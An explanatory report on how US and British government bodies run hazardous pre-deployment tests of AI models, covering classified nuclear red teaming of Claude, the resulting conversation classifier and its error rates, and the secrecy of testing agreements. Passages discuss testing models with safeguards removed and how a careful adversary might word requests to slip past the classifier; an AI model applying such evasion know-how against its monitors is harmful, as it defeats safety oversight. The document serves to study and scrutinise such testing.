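# Government institutes and classified settings as intermediaries for hazardous AI testing

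## Why some AI tests are hazardous and why governments run them

Before releasing a new model, frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) usually test what harm it could help a person do. This pre-deployment testing includes capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions about growing a pathogen. It also includes red teaming, in which experts act as misusers and try to get harmful help from the model. Most of this testing is no more dangerous than other software testing, but some of it is dangerous in itself. Since 2024, developers have handed many of the dangerous tests to government bodies in the United States and Britain. These bodies act as intermediaries between the developer and the public. They run or oversee the tests and decide what others learn about them.

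Some AI tests are hazardous because testers must hold material that can do harm if it spreads. To learn whether a model gives dangerous help, they need dangerous knowledge to check its answers against, a version of the model that won't refuse to answer, and a record of the answers.

### Answer keys, unprotected models and results

A harmless example is a bicycle lock maker that wants to know whether a chatbot could teach a stranger to open its best lock. The maker needs questions about the lock and an answer key that gives the correct way to open it. A thief who stole the answer key could learn to open the lock without the chatbot.

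Weapons tests have the same structure. The biological-weapons section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of tests on its own model, covers three tests that count a response as right only if it exactly matches a reference answer, so someone has to write and store those answers. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts such tests by how much they reveal. Some are already public. Others are private and cover dual-use skills, which are useful for medicine as well as weapons. The most sensitive tests are also private and cover workflows that correspond directly to those for harmful biological agents or deliberate stand-ins for them.

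Testers can also remove the hazardous material or replace it with something safer. Amazon's *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a public dataset whose makers filtered out sensitive information so that the test would not become a source of harm. Researchers also use proxy tasks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls benign, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. These substitutes make the results less accurate. A model that helps a novice grow a harmless bacterium probably helps with some dangerous ones too, but nobody can check how far the result carries over without running the dangerous version.

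The model being tested is also a hazard. Developers use refusal training, filters and monitoring to stop a model from giving harmful help. If a model refuses every question on a dangerous subject, testers learn only that it refuses. To find out what it knows, they need a copy without the refusals, and that copy will help anyone who gets hold of it. The scoring in the *Beam Model Technical Report* illustrates the problem. On the three exact-match tests, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that could answer everything but declines would get the same mark as one with no relevant knowledge. For a different biology test, the developer reports refusals separately, which is better, but what the model knows about the refused questions still goes unmeasured. That knowledge matters because safeguards can fail, and a thief who copies the model can try to remove them. According to NIST's *CAISI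 Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release, developers frequently give the US government's testing centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

The results of a test can also be hazardous. Suppose the chatbot gets four of the five steps for opening the lock right, but only when the user claims to be a locksmith. The manufacturer can use that finding to fix the chatbot, but a thief can use it to decide what to ask, how to ask it and which step to look up elsewhere. Some results are much more hazardous than others. Amazon published Nova Premier's score of 0.48 on a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, against 0.34 for the related model Nova Pro, and nobody can build anything with those two numbers. A full transcript of a successful attack, by contrast, could help someone repeat it. Much of the dispute over government secrecy is about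 how much detail between these two extremes a public report can safely include.

### Who could run the tests

The developer is the obvious candidate to run these tests because it already has the unprotected model and does not have to share it with anyone. It may use any public knowledge and can hire specialists, but it has no right to government secrets. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gives this as the reason a private company struggles to assess nuclear risks alone. A developer also answers mainly to its owners and customers, and a bad result delays its own product. When Meta reports that Code World Model performs at or below the level of comparable open models, readers have to trust the company's account of its private tests.

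A developer can instead pay a private firm to run the tests. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) records that, for an earlier set of models, Amazon used the consultancy Deloitte on biological risks and a smaller firm, Nemesys Insights, on radiological and nuclear ones. The biological work centred on a panel of 30 questions. A private firm may employ people with security clearances, but it can use government secrets only where the government lets it, and it sees only as much of the model as the client chooses to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of outside assessment at AI companies, found that evaluators typically cannot see a developer's internal processes or the systems it runs only in-house. Leading AI companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

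Civil society includes non-governmental, non-commercial bodies with an interest in the technology, such as universities and rights groups. They have the most freedom to publish, and no developer needs to approve their conclusions. But they are also in the worst legal position, because researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or publish what they find, risk unintentionally breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with, for example, the internet alone. Few universities could protect a frontier model without safeguards from a determined foreign state, and developers have little reason to give them one.

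The remaining option is a government body, which can lawfully hold secret knowledge and has the vetted staff, guarded rooms and closed networks to protect it. It answers to ministers or a president and, through them, to a legislature and the courts. Its advantage over the other three is mainly legal, since only it can decide to bring classified weapons knowledge and an unprotected commercial model together.

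Physical security is less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. Funding is also short. The US testing centre gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

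### Classified information

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law or order to people with a clearance and a need to know it. Officials grant a clearance after a background check if they judge that a person can be trusted with secrets up to a given level. In the United States the levels are confidential, secret and top secret, graded by the damage that disclosure could do. Need to know is a separate condition, so an engineer with a top secret clearance who works on submarines has no right to read the file on an AI model. The work must also happen on approved premises and computers, so a commercial model must be installed on an approved system before anyone can test it against classified information. Information on nuclear weapons design has its own category, Restricted Data, which is secret by statute no matter who produces it. Many official documents fall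 outside all these categories and still never reach the public. A White House spokesperson, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, said that the unclassified status of material on AI testing "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

### The three government bodies

CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order and sat within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency (NIST, 2024). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*). By October 2026, after a presidential order on vocabulary (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super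 Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" below means the centre under all three names.

UK AISI is its British counterpart. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute says it tests models for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of their safeguards.

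The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security. It tests AI models only for nuclear and radiological risks.

Neither AI institute is a regulator, so neither can order a developer to submit a model or forbid a release, and testing is voluntary. CAISI's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among its tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also describes UK AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary". President Trump kept this voluntary approach in June 2026 when he set up a review of models with strong cyber capabilities. His Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial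 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the scheme as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. It also noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer that knows this may find it hard to turn down an invitation from the same government.

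### Two claims about government testing

Supporters claim that government mediation lets dangerous testing happen safely. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an NNSA official said her agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to support such tests. There is some evidence that secret work can produce something usable outside. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that, after a year of red teaming, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic used to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or concerning. But the NNSA and Anthropic are both partners in the arrangement they praise. The claim of safety also depends on nothing having leaked, which outsiders can hardly check because an agency could keep a leak quiet.

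Critics claim that the arrangement hides important decisions from the public and shuts out independent testers. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. The text of the June order does not go that far, but the government has done little to dispel the suspicion. The Commerce Department removed an announcement of new testing agreements from its website within a week of posting it, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns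 Grow*. When Protect Democracy sued for the rules of the new review, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to the government letter cited in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

The part about independent testers is harder to lay at the government's door alone, because developers decide whom else they let in.

Both claims could be true. There is good reason to keep the answer key to a hazardous test secret, but much less reason to hide who ran the test, under what rules, and who decided that the model could be released. The White House position is that some of the evaluation process must stay secret too. That may be right for parts of it. For example, a published threshold for dangerous cyber skill could show a developer how to stay just below it. Each case has to be examined separately to see how much secrecy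 the hazard requires and how much exists for other reasons.

### Main events, October 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which leads to the US AI Safety Institute | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2024 | The NNSA begins red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet | Axios |
| 29 August 2024 | CAISI announces its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST |
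| October 2024 | A Biden memorandum calls for AI safety tests in classified settings | Axios |
| 18 December 2024 | UK AISI and CAISI publish a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 | AI Security Institute |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| February 2025 | The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
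| 3 June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | MeriTalk |
| 21 August 2025 | Anthropic announces the nuclear classifier it built with the NNSA | Axios |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| 11 May 2026 | Reporters find that the announcement has gone from the government website | Reuters |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified cyber benchmark | Federal Register |
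| June 2026 | Administration officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments | Hindustan Times |
| July 2026 | UK AISI publishes a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of the model Kimi K3 | AI Security Institute |
| 1 August 2026 | The White House finalises its voluntary review framework, by its own account | Protect Democracy |
| 1 September 2026 | Protect Democracy sues four agencies for the framework and related records | Protect Democracy |
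| 30 October 2026 | The government withholds all 30 records | Bot Mutiny |
| 8 November 2026 | Former officials say that the White House has asked CAISI staff to report to it informally | Associated Press |

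## Nuclear tests of Claude by the National Nuclear Security Administration

Government testing is easiest to defend for nuclear weapons. US law bars testers without a clearance from having the information needed to check a model's answers, and bars anyone who has it from telling them whether an answer is right. Anthropic therefore leaves the nuclear testing of its Claude models to the NNSA. The arrangement began in early 2024 and by August 2025 had led to a classifier that Anthropic runs on its users' conversations, but it has produced almost no public evidence on whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

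### Restricted Data and the answer key

Most information becomes classified only when an official acts to make it secret. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson explain that Restricted Data is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, this category covers certain information about nuclear weapons, which is secret from the moment it exists, even if a student works it out alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Anyone who communicates or receives such information intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face a fine and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a planned disclosure.

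The doctrine extends to secrets that someone pieces together from public sources. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for an article in the magazine *The Progressive* on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The department sued. It conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it presented concepts not yet disclosed "in conjunction with one another". The court, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Zhang and Henderson think the same reasoning could well apply to a chatbot, which combines public material in every answer. They add that although developers volunteer for nuclear testing, as they do for the other tests, the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs if either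 suspects that the model is disclosing nuclear secrets.

When a company tests alone, its staff might ask the model for a measurement in a weapon design and get a number. Unless they know the classified value, they can't tell whether the answer is dangerous or simply wrong. An official with a clearance could tell them, but a "yes" would confirm a secret. If the staff could submit twenty different numbers and learn which one was correct, they would also learn the classified value. And if the model's first answer was right, then on Zhang and Henderson's reading the company's computers already hold Restricted Data.

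A developer may also have a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to let the NNSA test for dangerous nuclear information instead of looking for it itself. In the *Progressive* case, the judge seems to have assumed that the publisher had "reason to believe" the information would do harm once the government had shown that it was potentially injurious. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could treat a developer the same way, especially one that has publicly warned of the risk. They quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers it had predicted a year before.

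In biology, unlike in nuclear weapons, private testers can write and mark many of the tests themselves. The consultancy Deloitte and two specialist organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science, helped to develop the long virology tasks that Anthropic uses. Private firms also do some nuclear work. Amazon hired Nemesys Insights to examine nuclear and radiological risks in its earlier Nova models. A firm without access to Restricted Data can check whether a model refuses a question or gets textbook physics right, but it can't check a model's answers about the secret parts of a weapon design, which a weapons programme couldn't find in published sources.

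States probably can't step in either. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers liable when their models' help with a weapon led to mass casualties, but it never became law. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act already regulates nuclear information and contains no clause that preserves state powers, so federal authority in this area may be exclusive.

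### From red teaming to a list of warning signs

Anthropic dates the start of the partnership to February 2024 in a system card (the safety document published with a model) and to April 2024 in its announcement of the classifier. Most likely, the parties agreed in February and the NNSA began work in April, when its staff started red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios reported that the testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot later expanded to include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025.

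The important design choice was to run Claude where the classified material was already held. The NNSA's questions and answer key could stay on an approved system with staff who already had clearances, and Anthropic's engineers never needed to see them. The drawback was that a copy of Claude had to be on a system outside the company. This was a minor drawback for a model that Anthropic already sold to the public, but it would be more serious for an unreleased model without safeguards.

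Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

The NNSA did share a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote it at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic's team. The list describes suspicious questions without explaining how to build a weapon, but someone planning to build one could still learn from it which questions to avoid and guess which parts of weapons development worry officials. Anthropic's announcement describes the list in general terms and reproduces none of it.

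Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then built the classifier from the list. Checking it was difficult because the NNSA couldn't share its classified material and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic described this gap between the two organisations as harder to deal with than the technical work. It therefore generated synthetic prompts modelled on examples from the NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the labels matched what they expected. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

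This is a clever way to get something useful out of a classified setting without the company learning why a given question is dangerous or the agency reading customers' messages.

### What the 96% figure measures

Anthropic reported that, in preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The remaining 5.2% of concerning prompts were misclassified as harmless. Axios first reported this error the wrong way round, then corrected its report.

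Those figures also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The classifier raised no false alarms, so its only mistakes were concerning prompts that it missed. These made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). In a set of 300, that means about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to support Anthropic's suggestion, based on zero false alarms, that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still get through 80 of them without an error about one time in twenty (0.963 to the power of 80 ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 3% on harmless nuclear questions. This calculation assumes that the published figures come from a single run over about 300 prompts and that the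 harmless prompts resembled what real people ask. The second assumption is generous, since Anthropic itself says that the synthetic examples were clearer than real traffic.

The evaluation was also somewhat circular, because the NNSA's indicators shaped the classifier, its examples shaped the test prompts, and its staff confirmed the labels. A high score is therefore good evidence that Anthropic understood what the officials meant, but much weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a careful engineer from a hostile state, who would presumably avoid wording requests like the official examples. Axios reported that Anthropic both trained and tested the classifier on the synthetic prompts. If it used the same prompts for both, a high score would have been even easier to get.

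### Rare conversations and false alarms

By August 2025 Anthropic had put the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It reported one case in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of its own red teamers, who were doing routine testing and didn't know the classifier was running. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts there were, and such prompts are probably easier to spot than those of someone trying to avoid attention.

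Anthropic also reported that the classifier wrongly flagged conversations from people who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, reviewed groups of flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these were harmless.

The second step matters because dangerous nuclear conversations are rare, so even a classifier with a tiny error rate can produce mostly false alarms. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and the classifier catches 94.8% of those, it would flag about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations in a set of 10 million. The number of false alarms among the 9,999,900 harmless conversations depends on the classifier's false-alarm rate across all traffic. Anthropic's announcement does not give that rate, so the rates below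 are also hypothetical.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | about 95 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | about 95 | 99.1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 95 | 91% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | about 95 | 51% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would find about 105 harmless conversations among the flags for each concerning one. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless conversations, about half of its flags would be wrong. To show by testing that a classifier is that accurate, Anthropic would need about 300,000 harmless conversations in a row without a false alarm, while the synthetic test included about 80.

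The true rate across all traffic is surely far lower than the rate on nuclear questions alone, since most people ask Claude about topics such as spreadsheets and recipes, which should not trigger a nuclear classifier. The rate goes up whenever a war or a film gets many people talking about nuclear weapons at once.

The classifier can still be useful even if most of the conversations it flags are harmless, as long as they are easy to check. The 96% figure is not the share of flagged users who are doing something wrong. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what it does about a user whose conversation still looks concerning after the second step, or whether the NNSA is told.

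### Whether other developers use the classifier

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The announcement doesn't name any company that had implemented it, and it is unclear whether any did later.

Other developers may find it harder to use the classifier than the spokesperson suggested. The NNSA wrote its list so that it could share it with Anthropic's team, but that doesn't mean the list is cleared for the whole industry. Anthropic also described other developers building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so a competitor would probably need its own agreement with the agency. Even with an agreement, a company that releases open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, would get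 little from the classifier because the company never sees most of the conversations.

Zhang and Henderson also regard open-weight models as the harder legal problem. If people can retrieve secret nuclear information from a model's weights, the weights themselves may be Restricted Data as soon as training puts the information there, and nobody can recall a model after its release. If a model stays on its developer's servers, filters can block an answer, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. Zhang and Henderson accept that private talks with the government might work for a handful of large companies. For everyone else, they want the government to set clear thresholds and a regular process, neither of which the NNSA's work with Anthropic provides.

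### What Anthropic publishes and what it learns

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has a single paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. In it Anthropic states that it runs no internal tests on the subject, relies on the NNSA and does not publish the results. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives Anthropic itself only "high-level metrics and guidance".

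The biology section of the same card runs to about a dozen pages and gives specific results. In a trial of creative biology, for example, people with access to the model did about twice as well as people without it, although experts judged no single plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. The closest the card comes to a nuclear finding is a judgement about all weapons of mass destruction together. Anthropic writes that current models fall short of its higher danger threshold, which a model would cross by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic gives no nuclear evidence for that judgement, and could hardly do so because it has only summaries.

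Before Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide how strictly to protect each model, staff write a report on what the model can do and a separate internal team criticises the report. On nuclear risk, that team has very little information to work from. If the NNSA's testers asked poor questions, or didn't try hard enough to get past Claude's refusals, nobody at the company could easily tell, because only a reviewer with a security clearance could check.

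Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. A published score like the one Amazon gave for laboratory protocols would be riskier here, because a weapons programme could use it to choose between companies' models, and a breakdown by topic would be worse. But much other information would reveal nothing about weapons, such as whether the NNSA tested Opus 4.6 before its release, how long it spent, whether it used a version without safeguards, and whether it raised any objection. The paragraph on nuclear risk includes none of this. Whether the NNSA tested the model before release matters most to the public, because Anthropic's maintaining "a formal partnership" to evaluate its models does not mean that the NNSA has tested any particular one.

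Later documents contain even less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers four categories of catastrophic risk under a new version of the company's safety policy. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, the others concern sabotage by AI models and automated research, and none covers nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, includes chemical and biological weapons among the areas it assesses, but not nuclear weapons. By July, thresholds for chemical and biological weapons had replaced the old ones for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no nuclear section.

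That doesn't prove that the tests stopped. Anthropic says in the *Risk Report* that it focuses on a few especially important catastrophic risks but still considers others important. It may have decided that chatbots pose less danger with nuclear weapons than with pathogens, which would be reasonable. Still, someone who read only the July contents list wouldn't know that the NNSA had ever tested Claude.

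### Whether a chatbot adds nuclear risk

One objection to the NNSA's tests is that they will find nothing, because a model trained without secret data has no secrets to reveal. Anthropic lists the sources on which it trained Opus 4.6, including public web pages, licensed data and conversations from users who agreed, and the list does not include government secrets.

The objection fails logically, because people have worked out nuclear secrets without access to classified information. Morland did it for a magazine. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. A model that has read far more physics than Phillips might manage something similar, or it might produce a design that looks right but isn't. Only someone who knows the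 answer can tell the two apart, so a classified test of a model trained on public data can be meaningful.

The same examples support a better objection. The relevant measure is uplift, and a chatbot may add little today if a student could already do this with a library in 1976. Turning a paper design into a bomb also requires plutonium, which no chatbot can supply, and Phillips himself wanted stronger safeguards on its manufacture and use. Zhang and Henderson similarly end by asking whether governments should put less effort into restricting information and more into the later steps between knowledge and a weapon.

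This objection seems close to decisive for one person working alone, who lacks the material. It is weaker for a state programme that already has material or can make it. Such a programme employs physicists who can read the public literature themselves, so useful help would mean saving them months of work or warning them off a design that fails. Anthropic's higher threshold describes roughly that kind of help, which is the more convincing reason to test. Zhang and Henderson also single out AI systems that can carry out research on their own and might reconstruct secrets by using other tools, which Phillips's library could not do for him. Claude Opus 5 can work for hours with software tools, so the NNSA's 2024 conclusions about Claude 3 Sonnet, whatever they were, are of little use in assessing it.

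The public figures on the classifier, including the 96% figure that became the partnership's most widely reported result, don't show whether Claude was ever dangerous on nuclear weapons. The classifier measures what users ask about, so it would flag a question on bomb design however useful Claude's answer was. Measuring the danger would require an uplift trial, in which groups of physicists worked with and without the model and officials with clearances graded the results. The NNSA may have run one.

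### The Pentagon dispute of 2026

When Axios described the pilot in November 2024, it was unclear whether this kind of testing would continue after the change of president. The partnership did continue, and the classifier came out seven months into President Trump's second term. Later trouble came from a contract unrelated to testing.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for military uses of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose. According to the Washington Post, the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal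 agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that on 27 February the administration told all US agencies to stop using the company's technology. President Trump gave them six months to phase it out.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 4 March, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Federal law defines that risk as the chance that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Hegseth claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the formal notice as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

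That disagreement is mostly irrelevant to the nuclear tests, because the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department and its work with Claude is threatened by the president's order to all agencies. The order was awkward for the NNSA as a tester, since its staff have to use Claude to red-team it. An exception for safety testing would have been easy to write, but the agency mentioned none when *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) covered the dispute in early March. Its spokesperson said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The department's national laboratories had helped to build the classifier, and *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories in general did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

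The six months ran out at the end of August 2026, and it is unclear whether the NNSA still tests Claude. The July system card has no nuclear section. This may be because the dispute had ended the partnership, but a change of policy is at least as good an explanation, since the *Risk Report* had already dropped the nuclear category in February.

Anthropic runs the classifier and doesn't need the NNSA for its daily operation, but the classifier will become outdated without the agency's help. New models may give help that the old indicators don't cover, and Anthropic's staff lack the secret information they would need to identify which new questions are worrying. Anthropic can't replace the NNSA with a university or a consultancy, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts them in the same way as the company. The legal restrictions that justify using a government tester therefore also make a dispute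 with the government more damaging. Since neither side publishes results, the tests could stop without anyone outside noticing.

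## The US institute's testing agreements with AI developers

CAISI can examine unreleased models only because developers have agreed to let it, as it has no legal authority comparable to the NNSA's over nuclear secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI staff have used this access to find serious flaws, including two that OpenAI says it fixed within one business day. Most of the results are not public, and the text of the agreements does not appear to be either.

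### From the 2024 memoranda to the 2026 agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda give CAISI access to major new models before and after release and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISI also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two companies were among sixteen that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop judged that the new agreements went further because they let the government review the models.

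OpenAI and Anthropic signed the agreements during a push for binding rules, including the California bill on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement in a statement quoted by SC Magazine and said it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". He didn't mention California there, but a voluntary national scheme placed fewer demands on OpenAI than a state liability law would have.

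In May 2026 CAISI added the other three developers and said it had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, President Trump's July 2025 policy. NIST didn't say which clauses had changed, but it described the agreements' purpose differently. In 2024 it had presented them as support for safe and trustworthy AI under President Biden's executive order. In 2026 it described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government and said the agreements would also help officials understand international competition in AI.

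Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. CAISI's daily work probably changed less. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that CAISI's core function, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed much the same since the Biden years. It also reported that all five major US frontier developers were taking part, though its count leaves out Meta.

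### What is known of the terms

The May 2026 announcement, which the Commerce Department soon took down, mentions three things that the 2024 announcement does not: developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. OpenAI had already let the testers use a version of its o1 model without its full safeguards in 2024, and Anthropic supplied completely unprotected models in 2025.

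Support for classified testing would let CAISI bring models into classified settings and check their answers about biology or hacking against secret information, as the NNSA did for nuclear weapons. NIST didn't say how often CAISI has done this, or with whose models.

The experts come through the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. CAISI set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

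- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber-defence agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members help write new tests, take part in joint red teaming and regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations. This gives CAISI cheap access to specialists it couldn't afford to employ on its small budget. But it also means more agencies may handle hazardous results, and NIST hasn't explained which members see what.

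The other terms are mostly unknown, because NIST announced the agreements in press releases and did not attach the text of any of them. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, described her company's agreement only in general terms. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* quoted her as saying that it covers tests of Microsoft's frontier models, assessment of safeguards, and work on national security and large-scale public safety risks.

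Neither announcement gives an end date. The renegotiation shows that terms can change under a new administration, but not whether either side can end an agreement early or must give notice first.

The confidentiality terms are equally unclear. CAISI has tested advanced models that their developers had still not released by May 2026, and it hasn't named them, so it must keep some commercial secrets in practice. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreements also require silence about a dangerous finding in a model already on sale, which is a more important question.

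CAISI and UK AISI published two detailed joint reports in late 2024, so the original memoranda can't have prohibited all publication. Both institutes showed the developers their findings before release, but it is unclear from the reports whether the developers could block publication, could only correct errors, or were shown the findings as a courtesy.

The 2024 memoranda were not binding, so a developer can presumably refuse to submit a particular model. The 2026 agreements may be firmer, but CAISI probably cannot order a change, since NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". In a wider debate at the time, some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

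### The joint US and UK tests of late 2024

The first published test under the agreements covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the two institutes published their findings four weeks later. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate tests on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and compares the model with the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

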